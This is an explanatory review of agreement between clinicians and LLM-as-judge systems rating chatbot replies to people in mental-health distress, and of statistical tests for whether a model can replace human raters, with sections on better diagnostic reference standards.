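None of these figures from earlier studies fits the models' task. The models read half an hour of text, while the interviewers had met the participant and could draw on the whole conversation. A second human given only the same transcript might have agreed with the interviewer less than these figures suggest, and the models might then have matched or beaten that person. It is just as possible that a trained reader would have recognized the ordinary experiences that the models mistook for symptoms.

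The study's two experts scored a random tenth of the cases using only the summaries that Llama 3.3 70B had written. Their severity scores correlated with the interviewers' at 0.86, compared with 0.82 for the model's own scores. The experts did not score the transcripts, so the study doesn't show how closely people reading them would match the interviewers.

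## How well do experts and automated judges agree when rating chatbot replies to people in distress?

Clinicians who rate the same chatbot replies sometimes agree barely better than chance, and sometimes about as well as two clinicians who diagnose from the same recorded interview. Automated judges (language models that rate text in place of people) have come close to clinicians in studies where the clinicians agreed well with each other. Agreement depends largely on what researchers ask the raters to judge.

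### Rating the chatbot instead of the patient

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) put this at roughly 1.2 million people.

Clinicians cannot read enough conversations to check whether a chatbot responds safely, so developers use automated judges. The judge receives a conversation and a rubric, a list of criteria with scoring instructions. It then rates, for example, whether the chatbot noticed that the user might be suicidal, asked about it and suggested a crisis line. Nobody diagnoses the user, and in many tests a second language model plays the user's part.

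Researchers validate an automated judge much as they validate a screening tool. Clinicians use the same rubric to rate a sample of the replies the judge rated, and the researchers calculate how well the two sets of ratings match. Clinicians diagnosing a patient can use criteria that their profession has tested for decades, but no accepted standard exists for how a chatbot should answer a suicidal person.

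### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, tested whether psychiatrists' ratings are consistent enough to train and evaluate chatbots. They wrote messages from imaginary users with problems ranging from suicidal thoughts to ADHD, varying how severe the symptoms were and how openly the user described them. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each replied to 90 messages.

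Three psychiatrists spent 90 minutes together reviewing the rating scales and practicing on other replies. Each then independently rated all 360 replies on eight factors, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), without knowing which model had written them.

| Factor | ICC, one psychiatrist | ICC, average of three | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | −0.203 |
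| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | −0.014 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | −0.001 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 0.067 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 0.435 | −0.024 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 0.062 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.532 | 0.131 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 0.209 |

On the scale the researchers used, any ICC below 0.40 is poor, so a single psychiatrist's ratings were unreliable on every factor. With all factors combined, only about 27% of the variation in ratings came from differences between the replies.

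Alpha was below zero for four factors, but the ICCs were positive. This suggests that the psychiatrists ranked the replies in weakly similar orders but used different parts of the scale, which lowers alpha more than it lowers this type of ICC. The paper takes the negative alphas to mean that when one psychiatrist scored a reply high, the others scored it low, but that pattern would have made the ICCs negative too.

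The raters disagreed most about boundaries, meaning how clearly a reply explains what a chatbot cannot do and when to see a professional. One psychiatrist, Rater C, gave 332 of the 360 replies a score of 2. Rater A gave 170 replies a 4, and Rater C gave 163 of those a 2.

The researchers then interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes:

- Rater A first asked whether a reply could hurt someone. On boundaries, A was satisfied if the reply did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.
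- Rater B cared most about whether a reply was warm and practical enough to lead someone to seek help. A person who gets a cold answer may close the chat and not try again.
- Rater C stressed users' cultural and social circumstances, which a chatbot cannot know. C gave high marks for boundaries only if the reply included an explicit reminder that it came from an AI and not a professional.

Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement reflects coherent clinical philosophies rather than careless rating. They doubt that more discussion would resolve it and object to averaging the ratings because the average may not represent anyone's judgment.

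The interviews make this explanation plausible for boundaries, but the rubric may also have contributed to the disagreement. A score of 4 requires a clear statement of the chatbot's role, while a 2 is for replies that have no disclaimer and also overstep into diagnosis or treatment. A reply that has no disclaimer but sensibly recommends seeing a doctor fits neither description. A and C might have agreed on two simpler questions, namely whether the reply mentions that it comes from an AI and whether it recommends professional help.

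The harm ratings fit the explanation less well. Rater C gave the highest average ratings of the three, 4.73 for severity and 4.78 for likelihood. In the published rubric, 5 means no foreseeable harm, so C apparently considered the replies safer than the other two raters did, although the paper interprets the high averages to mean that C saw the most danger. Each psychiatrist rated each reply only once, so the study cannot show whether the ratings reflect a stable outlook or inconsistency.

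The psychiatrists' ratings were further apart on suicide, where a bad reply could be fatal, than on most other topics. The mean absolute deviation, which measures the spread of the three ratings in scale points, was 0.60 for suicidal thoughts and 0.57 for self-harm, compared with 0.46 for ADHD. The paper describes suicide and self-harm as the worst areas, although its figure for replies that might reinforce hallucinations is also 0.60. The gap between suicide and ADHD is only 0.14 points (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.26).

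### Better agreement on suicide risk

Validation of Ethical and Responsible AI in Mental Health (VERA-MH), developed by the mental health company Spring Health, is an automated test of how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide. In an early version, the automated judge was far more lenient than clinicians. According to the *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025), 15 clinicians gave the top rating, "best practice", 46% of the time, while the judge gave it 88% of the time. Clinicians rated the chatbot's behavior as actively damaging in 7% of cases, and the judge never did.

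The developers then revised the rubric into a form with 30 specific items, such as whether the chatbot failed to ask directly about suicidal thoughts. The answers determine a rating on each of five dimensions. The best rating is "best practice" and the worst is "high potential for harm". A middle rating is for behavior that falls short of best practice but is unlikely to hurt anyone, and a fourth is for conversations with no sign of suicide risk.

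Bentley and colleagues tested this version on 90 simulated conversations. Six clinicians employed by Spring Health trained with the rubric, and three of them rated each conversation. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77 among the clinicians and ranged from 0.77 to 0.82 between the clinicians' consensus and four automated judges.

Comparing a judge with a consensus makes the judge look better, so counting disagreements between individual raters is fairer. Two clinicians gave different ratings in 229 of 1,350 pairs, and GPT-4o, acting as the judge, differed from an individual clinician in 232 of 1,350. GPT-4o therefore agreed with the clinicians almost exactly as often as they agreed with each other.

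The most common mismatch, in 63 of the 229 pairs, was between one clinician who chose "best practice" and another who chose "high potential for harm". The scoring rule helps explain this. One severe fault is enough for the worst rating, so two clinicians who differ on a single item can end up at opposite ends of the scale. The automated judges missed between 15% and 23% of the cases that the consensus rated "high potential for harm".

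GPT-4o agreed with the clinicians better when the simulated user was in imminent danger or spoke openly about suicidal thoughts. Many people hide such thoughts, and the simulated users did not reliably imitate this. The clinicians' impression of how much a user disclosed matched the researchers' instructions to the simulated user in only 37% of ratings. Agreement could be lower in real conversations with guarded users.

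### Psychosis and emotional support

*Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (Reese, Haimes and colleagues, 2026) examines chatbot replies to people with delusions or hallucinations. The researchers adapted 16 messages from published case descriptions and collected replies from four models. With psychologists and psychiatrists, they wrote seven yes-or-no criteria, such as whether a reply validates the user's delusion. Two people rated all 64 replies, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.80. They then discussed their differences and reached a consensus.

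Kappa with that consensus was 0.75 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.68 for Qwen and 0.56 for Kimi. A majority vote of the three models reached 0.74, no better than Gemini alone. Agreement varied much more across individual criteria. Gemini matched the consensus perfectly on whether a reply failed to suggest professional help. The majority vote had a kappa of 0.97 on that question but only 0.34 on whether a reply embellished the user's delusion. With 64 replies per criterion, these figures are imprecise.

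The two human raters had guidance from clinicians but no clinical training, so the study shows only that models can apply clinicians' criteria much as lay people do. Clinicians themselves might give different answers.

Chi and colleagues compared two automated judges with two clinically trained raters on 60 replies to people who were venting or asking for advice. The raters scored how far each reply soothed the user, reframed the situation, or endorsed the user's view of it. The next table shows weighted kappas. Its third column gives the kappa that a third expert would have with the average of the first two if all three agreed equally well with each other.

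| Behavior | Two experts | Third expert and experts' average (calculated) | Automated judges and experts' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soothing | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.67 and 0.72 |
| Reframing | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.71 and 0.65 |
| Endorsing | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.63 and 0.65 |

The judges did worse than a third expert would on soothing, slightly worse on reframing and better on endorsing. The advantage on endorsing may be due to chance, because the confidence interval for the experts' kappa runs from 0.04 to 0.64. The researchers had also selected replies with a wide range of endorsement, which tends to raise agreement on it.

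Lay raters did much worse than either. The ICC between individuals recruited online was 0.29 for soothing, 0.27 for reframing and 0.08 for endorsing.

### OpenAI's clinicians

In 2025, psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 ChatGPT replies in serious mental health situations for OpenAI. Clinicians agreed on whether a reply was desirable or undesirable in 71% to 77% of cases. OpenAI calls this agreement fair but does not report kappa. These percentages would imply a kappa of about 0.42 to 0.54 if half of the replies were undesirable, but only about 0.09 to 0.28 if a fifth were.

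OpenAI's automated evaluations rated the updated GPT-5 as compliant in 91% to 97% of difficult test conversations, but the post does not report how well those ratings matched the clinicians'. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) gives new safety results but no newer figure for agreement between clinicians.

### The wider range in healthcare

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li et al., 2026) reviewed 134 studies of automated judges across medicine and summarized three common measures of how well the judges matched human experts.

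| Measure | Studies | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 13 | 0.66 to 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Cohen's kappa | 10 | 0.59 to 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Correlation | 13 | 0.40 to 0.94 | 0.69 |

The judges generally agreed most with experts on well-defined tasks, such as checking the quality of medical images. Agreement was often among the lowest for open-ended counseling, and in one study GPT-4o's scores for counseling replies correlated with the experts' scores at only 0.48. But the highest correlation, 0.94, was for one part of a rubric for psychosocial safety, so agreement is not always poor on mental health topics.

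Measured agreement can depend as much on which human labels are used for comparison as on the judge. In one study, a judge agreed with at least one expert in 83% of cases but with the majority of experts in only 51%. The first standard is easy to meet when experts disagree, because the judge has to match only one of them.

These ranges may also be too favorable. Each covers no more than 13 of the 134 studies, and researchers whose judge failed may be less likely to publish the result.

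### Why the results differ so much

Some of the gap between Jafari's results and those for VERA-MH is probably due to differences in the replies, since an ICC or alpha is lower when the cases are more alike. In the VERA-MH study, 31% of the clinicians' ratings were "best practice" and 24% were "high potential for harm", so good and bad behavior were both common. Rater C's averages for harm, by contrast, were close to the maximum of 5.

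In *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) compared four automated judges with human experts on replies to 1,000 counseling messages. The intraclass correlation (ICC) was between 0.85 and 0.95 for how much guidance a reply gave, but between 0.26 and 0.69 for safety. Yet the judges' safety ratings were closer to the experts', with a mean squared error of about 0.5, compared with 0.9 to 1.5 for guidance.

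The experts' average safety scores for the nine chatbots were all between 4.46 and 4.96 out of 5, which left little difference for the judges to detect. These ICCs also compare each chatbot's average score, so they measure how well the judges ranked chatbots, not how well they rated single replies. A low ICC for safety does not show that raters would disagree about a plainly dangerous reply, and there may have been too few such replies to find out.

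Agreement also seems to depend more on what a question asks than on whether it has a yes-or-no answer. All seven of Reese's criteria were yes-or-no questions, but agreement ranged from poor to perfect. OpenAI's clinicians chose between two answers and disagreed on about a quarter of replies. Deciding whether a reply is desirable or embellishes a delusion takes more interpretation than checking whether it mentions professional help.

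Reese and colleagues describe two earlier studies that found very different levels of agreement. Moore and colleagues wrote a separate yes-or-no question for each message, and their two human raters reached a kappa of 0.96. Park and colleagues used broad criteria with a 10-point scale and found very little agreement between automated judges and people.

Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026), in *VERA-MH*, report that narrower questions improved agreement among clinicians and between clinicians and automated judges. In the revised version, the judge answers up to 35 questions one at a time, most of them yes or no, and each answer determines what comes next. But the early and revised versions were tested with different conversations and different numbers of clinicians, so the results cannot show how much the narrower questions contributed.

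Training may also explain part of the gap. Jafari and colleagues held only one session, partly because longer discussion could have made the psychiatrists conform to each other. Spring Health's clinicians received feedback after every 30 conversations, but their alpha was 0.81 after the first 30 and 0.77 after all 90. They may already have shared habits from working for the same company, and clinicians from elsewhere might agree less with them or with the company's rubric.

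Excluding boundaries, the most contested factor, would still have left Jafari's ICCs low, between 0.16 and 0.30. But with only three psychiatrists, one unusual rater can lower every figure, and the confidence interval for the combined ICC, 0.245 to 0.293, does not account for this. A larger panel would show whether Rater C's standard is rare or common among psychiatrists.

### Does a rubric that raters agree on measure the right thing?

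Reese and colleagues tested their criteria on three practice messages and refined the definitions that had caused disagreement. Such revisions can remove ambiguity, but they can also replace a hard question with an easy one. For example, raters will readily agree on whether a reply contains a crisis line, but it is harder and more important to judge whether the reply makes the person more likely to call.

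Rubrics can also contradict each other. OpenAI published an example of a good reply to a user who believed that aircraft were stealing their thoughts. ChatGPT denies that any outside force can do this, offers exercises to calm the panic, suggests professional help and invites the user to keep talking. Under Reese's criteria, only the suggestion of professional help is acceptable, while challenging a delusion, giving other advice and encouraging the user to continue all count as faults. Two groups of raters using different rubrics could therefore each agree perfectly among themselves and reach opposite verdicts on this reply.

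Narrow criteria do make such choices visible. When raters give a broad rating of boundaries, each decides privately whether a chatbot must remind users that it is an AI. If they instead check whether the chatbot gave that reminder, the rubric's developers have to decide in advance how much it matters, and others can challenge that decision. VERA-MH's developers invited comments from clinicians, AI developers and people with experience of suicidal thoughts before settling on their criteria.

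Agreement between raters who see only the conversation cannot show that these decisions were right, because that would take evidence of what happened to users afterwards. Rater A gave Jafari and colleagues the example of a reply that reassures someone that they are doing fine, which might feel supportive at the time but delay treatment for years.

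## Which statistical tests show that a model can stand in for a human rater?

To show that a model can replace a human rater, researchers must show that it is not worse than a human by more than a margin they set in advance. A high kappa does not show this, and neither does a non-significant difference between the model and humans. Tests designed for this purpose appeared in 2025 and 2026, but they need at least three human ratings of each case, and few psychiatric studies have that many.

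### Why a high kappa or a non-significant difference is not enough

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) point out in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* that there is no universal standard for how high a model's score must be. The right threshold depends on how well people do the same task. In one dataset that Omar and colleagues used, people who rated photo captions agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.87. When the best model replaced one of three raters, alpha was 0.85, and the model failed Omar and colleagues' test. In another dataset, people judged the star ratings of restaurant reviews with an alpha of 0.72. Panels that included a model reached 0.77 to 0.79, and all eleven models passed. A fixed threshold of 0.80 would have reversed both results.

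A non-significant difference may only mean that the study was small. In Lenz's study, GPT-5.1 did not differ significantly from the average clinician on any interview, but there were only three interviews. If clinicians match the reference standard in 70% of 50 cases and a model matches it in 60% of another 50, the difference is not significant, but its 95% confidence interval runs from the model being 29 points worse to it being 9 points better. With 2,000 cases each, a model that scores 67% is significantly worse than clinicians who score 70%, but the gap may be too small to matter.

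### Non-inferiority and equivalence

A non-inferiority test starts from the assumption that the model is worse than the human by at least the margin. Researchers usually reject this assumption only if the 90% confidence interval for the difference excludes a shortfall as large as the margin. With a margin of 10 points, the model in the small study fails because its interval extends to 26 points worse than the human, while the model in the large study passes because its interval extends only to about 5 points worse.

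An equivalence test also sets an upper limit, so a model that does much better than the humans fails too. Both kinds of test need a margin, which can't be calculated because it depends on how much loss people will accept in exchange for a cheaper or faster rater. If researchers choose the margin after seeing the results, they can make almost any model pass.

### The Alternative Annotator Test

Calderon and colleagues compare the model with each human rater in turn:

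1. At least three people and the model rate the same cases, usually 50 to 100.
2. The researchers leave out one person. For each case, they calculate what share of the remaining people gave the same rating as the model, and what share gave the same rating as the person left out.
3. The model scores a point if its share is at least as high as the person's. The person scores a point if their share is at least as high as the model's. In a tie, both score.
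4. A paired t-test shows whether the model's score is significantly higher than the person's score minus a margin, ε.
5. The researchers repeat this for every person and correct for the number of tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

Suppose clinicians A, B and C each read 100 transcripts and decide whether the patient is depressed. The researchers leave out A and compare both A's answers and the model's with those of B and C. When B and C disagree, any answer matches exactly one of them, so A and the model tie. The model can do better or worse than A only on transcripts where B and C agree. Say the model does better than A on 12 transcripts, does worse on 20 and ties on 68. Ties count for both, so the model scores 80% and A scores 88%.

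With ε = 0.2, the model has to beat 68%, which it does significantly (p ≈ 0.02). The result would remain significant after the correction if the results for B and C were similar. The model therefore wins against A, although A did better. With ε = 0.1, the model has to beat 78%, and its 2-point lead is far from significant.

Calderon and colleagues recommend a margin ε of 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled raters such as trained students, and 0.2 for experts, whose time costs more. This makes the test most lenient where the human raters are likely to be best. That may suit a researcher who needs thousands of labels, but it is hard to defend for a tool that helps decide who gets care. They accept any margin that researchers can justify, and they list the harm from mistakes among the possible reasons. The margin can determine the result, since in their data nearly every model passed with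 margins above 0.3 and nearly all failed with margins below 0.05.

Six models were tested on ten datasets, and on nine of these at least one model passed. One dataset contained experts' ratings of the emotional support that chatbots gave queer teenagers. GPT-4o passed overall, winning against three quarters of the experts. But the experts had answered ten questions about each reply, and on four of them every model failed. The models often struggled with questions that required emotional intelligence or an understanding of context. An overall pass can hide such failures, so researchers need to test each question separately.

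### AltRA-Test

The Alternative Annotator Test needs to know who gave each rating, and each person has to rate enough cases. In many datasets, different people rate different cases, or nobody recorded their identities. Omar and colleagues, who include all three inventors of the earlier test, designed AltRA-Test for such data. It works as follows:

1. Draw cases at random, with replacement, until the sample is as large as the original dataset.
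2. For each case, draw a panel of k human ratings, normally three.
3. Make a copy of each panel in which the model's rating replaces one of the human ratings.
4. Calculate Krippendorff's alpha for the human panels (Rₕ) and for the mixed panels (Rₘ).
5. Repeat this several hundred times. The model passes if Rₘ is higher than Rₕ minus the margin in at least 95% of the samples.

The margin grows with the disagreement between the humans:

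margin = c × (k꜀ / k) × (1 − Rₕ)

Here c is the largest proportional increase in disagreement that the researchers will accept, and k꜀ is the panel size for which they chose it. By default, c is 0.1 and k꜀ is 3. If three clinicians agree at 0.40, their disagreement is 0.60 and the margin is 0.06, so the mixed panel's agreement must stay above 0.34. In a panel of six, one replacement has about half the effect, and the formula halves the margin to 0.03.

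This is less strict than it sounds, because one of the three pairs of raters in a mixed panel is still two clinicians. If the model says yes as often as the clinicians do, the panel's alpha is the average over the three pairs. A mixed panel at 0.34 then means that the model agrees with each clinician at about 0.31, while the clinicians agree with each other at 0.40. Compared with the disagreement between clinicians, the panel's disagreement is 10% higher, but the model's disagreement with each clinician is 15% higher.

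Omar and colleagues chose c = 0.1 using simulations with known true answers. With 200 cases and four possible ratings, 98% of the models that were more accurate than the humans passed, and about 1% of the less accurate models did. With 100 cases, 88% of the more accurate models passed. With yes-or-no ratings, only 82% of them passed, even with 200 cases.

They then tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35.3%) with the default prompt, and in 95 (47.3%) with the best of up to five prompting methods. The second figure is probably too high, because the researchers picked each model's best method using the same cases they tested it on.

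One image dataset had established correct labels, so the test itself could be checked against them. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

Models that passed with 300 cases typically needed only about 111 to pass. This figure excludes models that failed with 300 cases but might have passed with more.

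The dataset closest to psychiatric severity rating contained 497 texts that three people had rated for loneliness on a five-point scale. The raters' alpha was 0.90, so a mixed panel needed an alpha above 0.89 to pass. No model passed, and the best model's panel reached 0.61.

### The Statistical Turing Test

He, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, test whether a model is indistinguishable from a human rater. They replace each member of a human group in turn with the model, average the resulting alphas and compare that average with the alpha of the all-human group. They then use two one-sided tests to check whether the difference is within a set margin in both directions. The margin is a fraction, such as one half, of the difference in alpha between two separate groups of people who rated the same items. The method needs at least four raters and 80 items.

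GPT-4o mini passed on film ratings but not on the truthfulness of political statements. For the statements, alpha was nearly the same among the humans (0.098) as with the model (0.100), but the margin averaged only 0.034 and varied widely between runs, and the difference was too uncertain to establish equivalence (p = 0.155). When the researchers replaced the human ratings with random labels, alpha was still 0.090. The humans agreed so little, and each group was so large, that replacing one member with almost anything would have barely changed alpha.

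Basing the margin on real differences between people avoids an arbitrary number, but if the two human groups have the same alpha, the margin is zero and no model can pass.

An equivalence test also fails models that are better than the human raters. In Omar's simulations, adding the upper limit to AltRA-Test reduced the share of these models that passed from 98% to 3%. This is the right result if researchers want to study how people's judgments vary, because a very consistent model would hide that variation. For screening, a non-inferiority test makes more sense, because a model should not fail for detecting depression more accurately than clinicians do.

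### When more than one rating is defensible

All three tests normally use ratings from people who had to choose one answer. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, show why this can mislead. Suppose a clinician and an automated judge would both rate a chatbot's reply as "safe" and "unsafe" if they could select every reasonable answer. If they can select only one, and the clinician tends to choose "unsafe" while the judge tends to choose "safe", the data show a disagreement even though both would have selected the same two answers.

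The proposed remedy is to have raters mark every answer they consider reasonable; these answers form a "response set." Another remedy is to add an answer such as "maybe" for cases that could go either way. In simulations, one rating per case with this added answer was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings without it. Collecting three ratings instead of one helped more than any other change tested.

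The final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. Judges selected using single-answer ratings performed up to 31% worse than judges selected using response sets.

Response sets could also have clarified the dispute over boundaries among Jafari's three psychiatrists, where A often gave a 4 and C a 2. If A and C had both marked 2 and 4 as reasonable, they would have differed only in which score they preferred, but if each had marked only the score they gave, their standards would have conflicted.

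Different groups may also hold different standards. Omar and colleagues tested models on 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had rated for safety. Four models passed when the panels were drawn from all the raters. When the researchers ran the test separately in 13 demographic groups, only one of the four passed in every group, and the other three each failed among Latinx raters.

### A typical psychiatric dataset

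The tests can give very different results when a disorder is uncommon. Suppose again that 10% of people are depressed and that three clinicians each have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, with independent errors. Their alpha is 0.31, so the mixed panel's alpha must stay above 0.24 to pass AltRA-Test. The table shows the expected results for three models. The middle columns give the share of cases in which the model does better or worse than the left-out clinician in the Alternative Annotator Test.

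| Model | Better than the clinician | Worse than the clinician | Alpha of the mixed panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 8.6% | 0.2% | 0.45 |
| As accurate as a clinician | 7.7% | 7.7% | 0.31 |
| Flags nobody | 7.6% | 5.2% | 0.11 |

In the Alternative Annotator Test, the tool that flags nobody does slightly better than a clinician. When the other two clinicians agree, they have usually both said no, and the tool never raises a false alarm. With 100 transcripts, the tool would normally pass, even with ε = 0.1. It would normally fail AltRA-Test, because that test uses alpha, which corrects for chance agreement.

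Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that a model can pass by always giving the most common rating. To prevent this, they give more weight to cases with a rarer majority rating, so that each rating counts equally overall. In this example, the weighting puts the left-out clinician 11 points ahead of the tool. The tool should then fail with a margin of ε = 0.1, but it could still pass with the margin of 0.2 recommended for experts if there were enough transcripts.

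The perfect model would fail an equivalence version of AltRA-Test, because it raises alpha by 0.14 and the margin is only 0.07.

One hundred transcripts would be too few to fairly test a model exactly as accurate as these clinicians. By a rough calculation, such a model would pass AltRA-Test only about one time in five, and it would need around 700 transcripts to pass four times in five. The usual advice to use about 100 cases works best for models that are clearly better than the humans, and for ratings with more than two categories.

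Neither test can detect errors that the model shares with the clinicians. In the earlier example, the three clinicians who often mistook physical illness for depression have an alpha of 0.67, and a model passes if the mixed panel's alpha stays above 0.64. A perfect model lowers the panel's alpha to 0.57 and fails, while a model that flags everyone with either depression or the physical illness raises it to 0.77 and passes.

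A pass is also weak evidence when the human raters barely agree, because the margin is wide and a model that answers at random resembles them. In Omar's simulations, random models never passed when the human alpha was between 0.1 and 0.2, but they passed in 62% to 92% of runs when it was below 0.05. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only if the human alpha is at least 0.2.

### Which studies have enough raters?

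Most of the psychiatric studies described so far have only one or two human ratings per case.

| Study | Cases | Human ratings per case | Suitable for these tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bentley and colleagues | 90 conversations | 3 | Yes |
| Jafari and colleagues | 360 replies | 3 | Enough ratings, but too little agreement |
| Lenz and colleagues | 3 interviews, 100 symptoms each | 39 to 53 | Enough ratings, but too few patients |
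| *Large Language Models for Distress Rating in Korean Psycho-Oncology Interviews* | 101 patients | 1, or 2 for 30 patients | No |
| Reese and colleagues | 64 replies | 2 | No |
| Chi and colleagues | 60 replies | 2 | No |
| Zhu, Tashevski and colleagues | 678 transcripts | 1 | No |

Bentley's study of suicide-risk conversations fits the test best, because the clinicians also agreed well with each other. If all mismatches count equally, c = 0.1 allows the judge to disagree with a clinician about 15% more often than two clinicians disagree with each other. The clinicians gave different ratings in 229 of 1,350 pairs, so the limit would be about 263. GPT-4o disagreed with a clinician in 232 pairs, well below that limit, but only the full test would show whether 90 conversations are enough to rule out chance.

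The psychiatrists in Jafari's study rated enough replies for either test, but their agreement (alpha) reached 0.2 on only one of the eight factors, active listening. On the other seven, a model that passed would show little more than that it was as inconsistent as the psychiatrists.

Researchers could easily run both tests on the 100 symptoms in each interview in Lenz's study. But both tests require independent cases, and symptoms of the same patient are not independent, so a pass would apply only to that interview.

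Researchers who can afford only one expert diagnosis per patient can use a version of Calderon and colleagues' test that treats the expert's diagnosis as the reference. It compares how well the model and less qualified people match that diagnosis. For example, three trainee psychologists could rate 100 of the transcripts from the study in which Zhu, Korhummel and colleagues compared models with SCID diagnoses. The test would then show whether the models matched the SCID diagnoses as well as the trainees did. The result would depend heavily on how skilled the trainees were, because a model can pass easily when it is compared with poor raters. Calderon and colleagues therefore urge researchers to describe the raters in detail and publish their ratings.

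## What can serve as a better standard than one clinician's judgment?

A panel of experts who assess each patient independently is a better standard than one clinician, and it improves if the experts also learn how the patient fares over the following months. But a panel still makes the errors that its members share. To detect those, researchers need other evidence, such as whether people who are screened end up healthier than people who are not.

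### Panels and adjudication

A majority vote of three clinicians is a much fairer standard than one clinician's diagnosis, but only if they judge independently. If two of them defer to a senior colleague, the majority vote is just that colleague's opinion, and the perfect model's measured sensitivity in the earlier example drops from 78% back to 47%. Researchers can guard against this by having each expert record a rating before any discussion, as Lenz's three experts did.

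Adjudication saves time by calling in an extra expert only when the first two disagree. One example comes from the trial of Canvas Dx, software that helps doctors diagnose autism in young children. It combines questionnaires from a parent and a doctor with analysts' ratings of home videos. Megerian, Dey and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of an artificial intelligence-based medical device*, tested it on 425 children whose parents or doctors were concerned about their development. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) described the reference standard in a summary reprinted in Innolitics' *Cognoa ASD Diagnosis Aid Validation Study*:

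1. A specialist examined the child on video, without stating any conclusion aloud.
2. A second specialist watched the video and read the medical history.
3. If the two agreed, their diagnosis stood. If not, a third specialist reviewed the case and the majority decided.

The second specialist agreed with the first on 79% of the children. Kappa was about 0.49 if each specialist diagnosed autism in 29% of the children, which was the study's final rate. The third specialist sided with the second in 57% of the disputed cases, so the panel overturned the first specialist's diagnosis for about 12% of the children.

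This procedure used an average of 2.2 specialists per child. It could not catch an error that the first two shared, and all the reviewers relied on the same examination, so a child who behaved unusually that day could have misled everyone.

### Spitzer's LEAD standard

In 1983 Robert Spitzer proposed a fuller standard, called LEAD for "longitudinal, expert, all data":

- **Longitudinal:** the experts consider how the patient's condition develops after the first assessment.
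- **Expert:** experienced clinicians make separate diagnoses, then discuss their differences and agree on one.
- **All data:** they also use information from relatives, hospital staff, records and tests.

LEAD reduces errors from relying on a single conversation. When a patient tells two interviewers different things, as often happened in Brown's study, a relative or an old medical record may show which account is right. The experts can also revise a diagnosis over time, for example from depression to bipolar disorder if the patient later has a manic episode.

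Habits that clinicians share can still bias a LEAD diagnosis. The New York psychiatrists who overdiagnosed schizophrenia might have done so even with six months of notes. Research teams can also apply LEAD differently, because it does not specify how long follow-up lasts or how much weight each source gets. It is expensive too, because several experts have to review a thick file on every patient months after the first assessment.

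The experts should not see the screening tool's result, even though it is part of "all data", because it could sway the diagnosis used to judge the tool. The experts also know far more about the patient than a model that reads one transcript, so researchers should give other clinicians only that transcript and score them against the same LEAD diagnosis.

### Labels that record uncertainty

A yes-or-no label doesn't show whether the expert was sure. One remedy is to add an "unable to judge" category, like the "not assessable" option in Lenz's study. This takes almost no effort and means experts don't have to guess, but researchers have to decide how to score a model that gives an answer when the experts did not.

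Experts can also rate their confidence in each diagnosis. These ratings are just as easy to collect, but they are a poor guide to whether a colleague would agree. In the Canvas Dx trial, the first specialist was "somewhat" or "completely" certain of 95% of the diagnoses, yet the second specialist disagreed with 21%.

The most informative label is the full distribution of ratings. Suppose five clinicians read transcripts from two patients. All five diagnose depression in the first patient, and three diagnose it in the second. A majority vote labels both patients depressed, while a distributional label records 100% and 60%. If a model gives the second patient a 60% probability of depression, its average squared error against the five answers is 0.24. A prediction of 100% has an error of 0.40, so this scoring method favors probabilities that match the share of clinicians who diagnosed depression.

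Estimating the share of clinicians who would diagnose a patient takes many raters. If the true share is 60%, the estimate from a panel of five has a standard error of 22 percentage points, and even a panel of 20 has one of 11 points. The share is also a measure of opinion. It equals the probability that the patient is ill only if 60% of the patients whom 60% of clinicians would diagnose are in fact ill, and likewise for every other share.

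### When the experts are unsure

EarliPoint, another aid to autism diagnosis, tracks where children look while they watch short videos of social scenes. *Eye-Tracking-Based Measurement of Social Visual Engagement* (2023), published in JAMA, compared its results with specialists' diagnoses of 475 children aged 16 to 30 months at six US centres. The specialists did not know the eye-tracking results and recorded whether they were certain of each diagnosis. The lead and senior authors co-founded the company that makes the device and own shares in it, according to *Digital Mental Health*, a review of FDA-authorized products.

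The paper reports results for all the children and for those with a certain diagnosis. The other figures in this table are calculated from counts published by the FDA (2025).

| Experts' diagnosis | Children | Sensitivity | Specificity | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 475 | 71% | 81% | 0.52 |
| Certain | 335 | 78% | 85% | 0.64 |
| Uncertain | 140 | 56% | 68% | 0.24 |

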